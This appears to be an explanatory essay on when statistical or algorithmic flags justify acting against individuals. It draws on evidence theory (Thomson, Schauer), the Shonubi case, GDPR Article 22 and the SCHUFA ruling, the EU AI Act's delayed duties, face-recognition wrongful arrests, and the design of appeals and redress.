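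In an influential 1986 argument, Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a court needs individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal link to what the defendant did. If a witness says she saw the man climb the fence, his climbing it would explain her testimony. The ticket count has no such link to him, because it would be almost the same whether or not he had paid.

Frederick Schauer replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence relies on generalisations. A jury believes a witness who has good eyesight and stood close by because such witnesses are usually right about what they saw. If they are right 80% of the time, the jury is also relying on a statistic about other people, even if nobody states the number. Schauer thinks society can't do without such generalisations, and he defended a rule that made American airline pilots retire at 60, although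 many older pilots could fly safely.

Schauer is right that no evidence is free of generalisation, but he doesn't show that every statistic is an acceptable basis for blaming someone. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed judging evidence by whether it would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. A good witness would probably not have reported a man who paid at the gate, while the ticket count would have implicated him anyway. They connect this test with incentives, because a spectator gains nothing by paying if a court will hold every spectator liable regardless of what he did.

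This test works better for fraud scores than Thomson's does. Someone who invents an identity creates a new credit file, so a short file can be an effect of fraud and appears to have the causal link that Thomson wanted. But a refugee who arrived six months ago would have a short file even if she were honest, so the file is almost no evidence against her, although it may be good evidence against a 40-year-old man who says he has always lived in Ohio.

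The test can exclude strong evidence. If 999 of 1,000 spectators hadn't paid, one particular man almost certainly didn't pay, but the test would still exclude the count because it would be the same whether or not he had. A court that cares mainly about accuracy would accept the count. The dispute matters less for the systems described here, because few of them produce flags that are nearly that accurate.

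### When the numbers come from other people

Cohen's organiser sues a spectator using ticket counts from the rodeo that the spectator attended. A fraud model that scores a refugee using data about other populations has weaker evidence, as if the organiser had relied on ticket sales from a football match in another city.

A US court faced a milder version of this problem in the 1990s. Charles Shonubi was caught flying into New York from Nigeria with 427 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, including on seven earlier trips. The trial judge estimated that total partly from the loads of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. In 1997 an appeals court rejected the estimate and required specific evidence about Shonubi's own earlier trips.

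Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson pointed out in 2001 that Shonubi was also a toll collector on a New York bridge. Statistics on toll collectors would presumably have suggested that he had smuggled much less, and no one can tell from the numbers alone which group to use. The problem is worse for an unrepresented group, because the most relevant statistic doesn't exist and the bank can choose only among statistics about other people.

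Schauer's defence of generalisations covers only those with a sound statistical basis. A bank that has never tested its model on recent refugees doesn't know whether its generalisation about short credit files has such a basis for them. The bank is relying on the statistic, so it should have to show that the statistic applies to a refugee applicant. Until it does, her score can be a reason to look at her application, but it shouldn't be a reason to refuse it.

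### Weak evidence and grave harm

This is easier to accept for credit cards than for bombs. In the earlier example of a group of 50,000 people, about 1 flag in 445 identified a real threat. Suppose each real threat would destroy a plane carrying 200 people. If officers spend ten minutes searching each flagged person, innocent travellers lose about 74 hours in total for every attack stopped. It would be absurd to let 200 people die to save 74 hours. The passengers have rights too, and they have no more control over the quality of the data than the flagged traveller does.

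This argument justifies a search, but people can easily take it to justify much more. Holding each flagged person for a month would take a total of 37 years of liberty from innocent people for each attack stopped, and a good search would already have removed most of the danger.

Uncertainty about the group widens the difference between these measures. Suppose nobody knows whether 1 flag in 50 is right for this group or only 1 in 50,000. For each attack stopped, searches take up about 8 hours of innocent travellers' combined time in the first case and roughly a year in the second, and either may be worth it to save 200 lives. Detention takes about 4 years of their time in the first case and more than 4,000 years in the second. The search is defensible at either rate, but whether detention is defensible depends heavily on which rate is right. That is a good reason to permit only milder actions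 as uncertainty grows.

Officers may have to take drastic action on weak evidence when no milder measure would work in time, but governments tend to claim too readily that this is the case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched university and residents' records for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and had links to particular countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia they went through about 5.2 million records and found about 11,000 matches. The nationwide search led to no known terrorism charges.

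Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006, in a case brought by a Moroccan student, that a general threat of terrorism was not enough for such a search. The police needed facts pointing to a concrete danger, for example that someone was preparing an attack. The Court applied this condition even to searching the records, which is stricter than the argument above requires. It worried partly about the stigma for people who shared the attackers' religion and background. Someone who thinks a quiet database search does little harm might reasonably disagree with the Court, but not if the police go on to question 11,000 students.

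### Automated decisions in EU law

European law already contains part of a right to individual judgment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed to it, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

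A company could try to avoid the rule by calculating scores and leaving the decisions to another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells people's credit scores to banks. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to people whose scores were too low.

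The judges wanted to avoid a gap in which the bank had to explain a score it didn't understand, while the agency that understood it had no duty to explain. The ruling also means a company can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But the Court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

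The GDPR doesn't cover police work against crime. A separate directive restricts purely automated police decisions, but national law can authorise them if it provides safeguards, including human intervention.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The preamble's examples of such traits include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

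The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the banned practice as "individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction", but the ban is narrower than that phrase suggests. It covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and the word "solely" leaves room for argument. A police force might add one old arrest to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applies, though such an arrest is hardly a fact linked to a future crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places.

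Most of the other protections apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed many of them. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Standards bodies had published only one of those standards by then.

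| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Check of biometric matches by two people | 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them | 2 December 2027 |

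The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The 2024 text gave the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS, until the end of 2030.

The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, resist over-relying on it, and override it. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

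Two reviewers also help less if they look at the same pictures. Suppose each confirms 30% of false matches. Both would confirm only 9% if their mistakes were independent, but the figure could be close to 30% if both mistake the same resemblance for a match. The rule would protect people better if one reviewer had to check something other than the face.

Article 86 gives people who face a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask whoever used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, doesn't postpone Article 86. But it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an agency could argue that no systems count as high-risk yet.

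Even after December 2027, someone like the refugee might not benefit. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A European bank would owe her an explanation under Article 86 if it refused her because of a low credit score, but it might not if the reason was a high fraud score. She would then have to rely on the GDPR. Welfare offices would find it harder to avoid the duty, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that help decide whether to grant or withdraw essential public benefits.

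### An arrest needs more than a match

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, so people wrongly arrested after a face match have relied on the Fourth Amendment, which requires probable cause for an arrest. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

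On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

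This is an early ruling on whether to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith also refused, for now, to grant him qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established law. Other courts don't have to follow a federal trial judge's decision.

Police should already know that a face match needs corroboration. Osorio's complaint says that the Florence department's own policy treated face matches only as leads. A model policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (KLC, 2025) also states that facial recognition doesn't by itself establish probable cause.

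It is harder to say what counts as corroboration. Detroit police investigating a carjacking ran petrol station video through facial recognition, then put Porcha Woodruff's picture in a photo line-up. The victim picked her, and police arrested her. She sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in August 2025, holding that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). Her lawyer said she would appeal.

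If both decisions stand, a police department could meet the Kentucky standard by adding a photo line-up to every match, but the Detroit watch theft showed that a line-up adds little. The better rule requires corroboration from something unrelated to the face, such as phone records. Police should also tell the judge who issues the warrant how many photographs the software searched, and whether anyone has measured its error rate for people like the suspect.

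### What makes an appeal work

These rights are of little use to people who don't know that software has flagged them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. The agency sent many of them questions through online accounts they no longer checked, and if they didn't reply within about ten days, it could treat their silence as evidence of fraud. It later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that about 93% of the accusations were wrong. An agency should try more than one way of reaching people, in a language they understand, and should never treat a failure to reply as evidence of guilt.

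Security agencies have good reason to withhold notice, since it may warn a terrorist that they are watching him. But secrecy can hide a simple mistake for years. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US No Fly List. The government fought her lawsuit, and a judge did not order it to correct its records until 2014. A court can reduce this danger by letting a lawyer with security clearance challenge secret evidence on the person's behalf.

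The person then needs reasons she can respond to. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complicated formula did not qualify as one. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

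That works well for someone who can change the data. A bank could truthfully tell the refugee that she would have got the card with a three-year-old credit file, but this would be useless to her. It would be better to explain that the bank's model treats short files as a warning sign and that proof of when she arrived could answer it. US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, at least if the applicant asks, but it doesn't require them to say what evidence would change their decision.

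She must also be able to submit evidence that nobody expected. Most models have fixed inputs, as Cen and Raghavan point out, whereas a judge can take a new fact into account. An online appeal form that accepts only a utility bill or a tax return loses this advantage. The form should also accept an explanation and unusual documents, such as a letter from a refugee shelter. The bank should check whatever it easily can itself, because a newcomer may be unable to get documents from a country she fled.

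Few people appeal even when they have a good case. The health research group KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the care requests that US Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2023, and that the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals they reconsidered. That is roughly 96 reversals per 1,000 refusals. Nobody knows how many of the 880 or so refusals that weren't appealed would have been reversed. Those cases were probably weaker on average, but it's unlikely that all of them were. These figures cover medical care, not fraud accusations, and people who fear the authorities may be even less willing to appeal.

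When an appeal succeeds, the organization should look for other people with the same problem. If a bank learns from one refugee's appeal that its model misreads short credit files, it can re-examine everyone it refused for that reason in the past year. This helps people who didn't know how to appeal, and it costs much less than waiting for each of them to complain.

The agency should face stricter deadlines than the person. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond to a request and can extend that by two more. Someone applying for a credit card may be able to wait that long, but a family living on benefits can't. An agency that can't decide quickly should keep paying the family until it does, unless it has strong evidence specific to them. At an airport, a decision has to come within minutes to be useful, so someone with the power to clear a traveller has to be on duty.

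A correction has to reach every copy of the record. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a man she calls Nick, whom Jacksonville police wrongly arrested after faulty use of facial recognition. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but they failed to remove a police report. Agencies can prevent this only if they log who received each flag, so that they can send those people the correction. Developers who use the records as training data also need the correction.

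Deleting the record doesn't always protect the person, though. If police erase the record of a false match but leave the man's photograph in the database, the software may match him to the same suspect again next year, and no one will know that he has already been cleared. The US government's redress programme for travellers deals with this by giving people a number to add to their flight bookings, which helps airlines and officials distinguish them from someone on a watchlist. The government has said that about 98% of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist, and a lasting record of that helps them more than deletion would.
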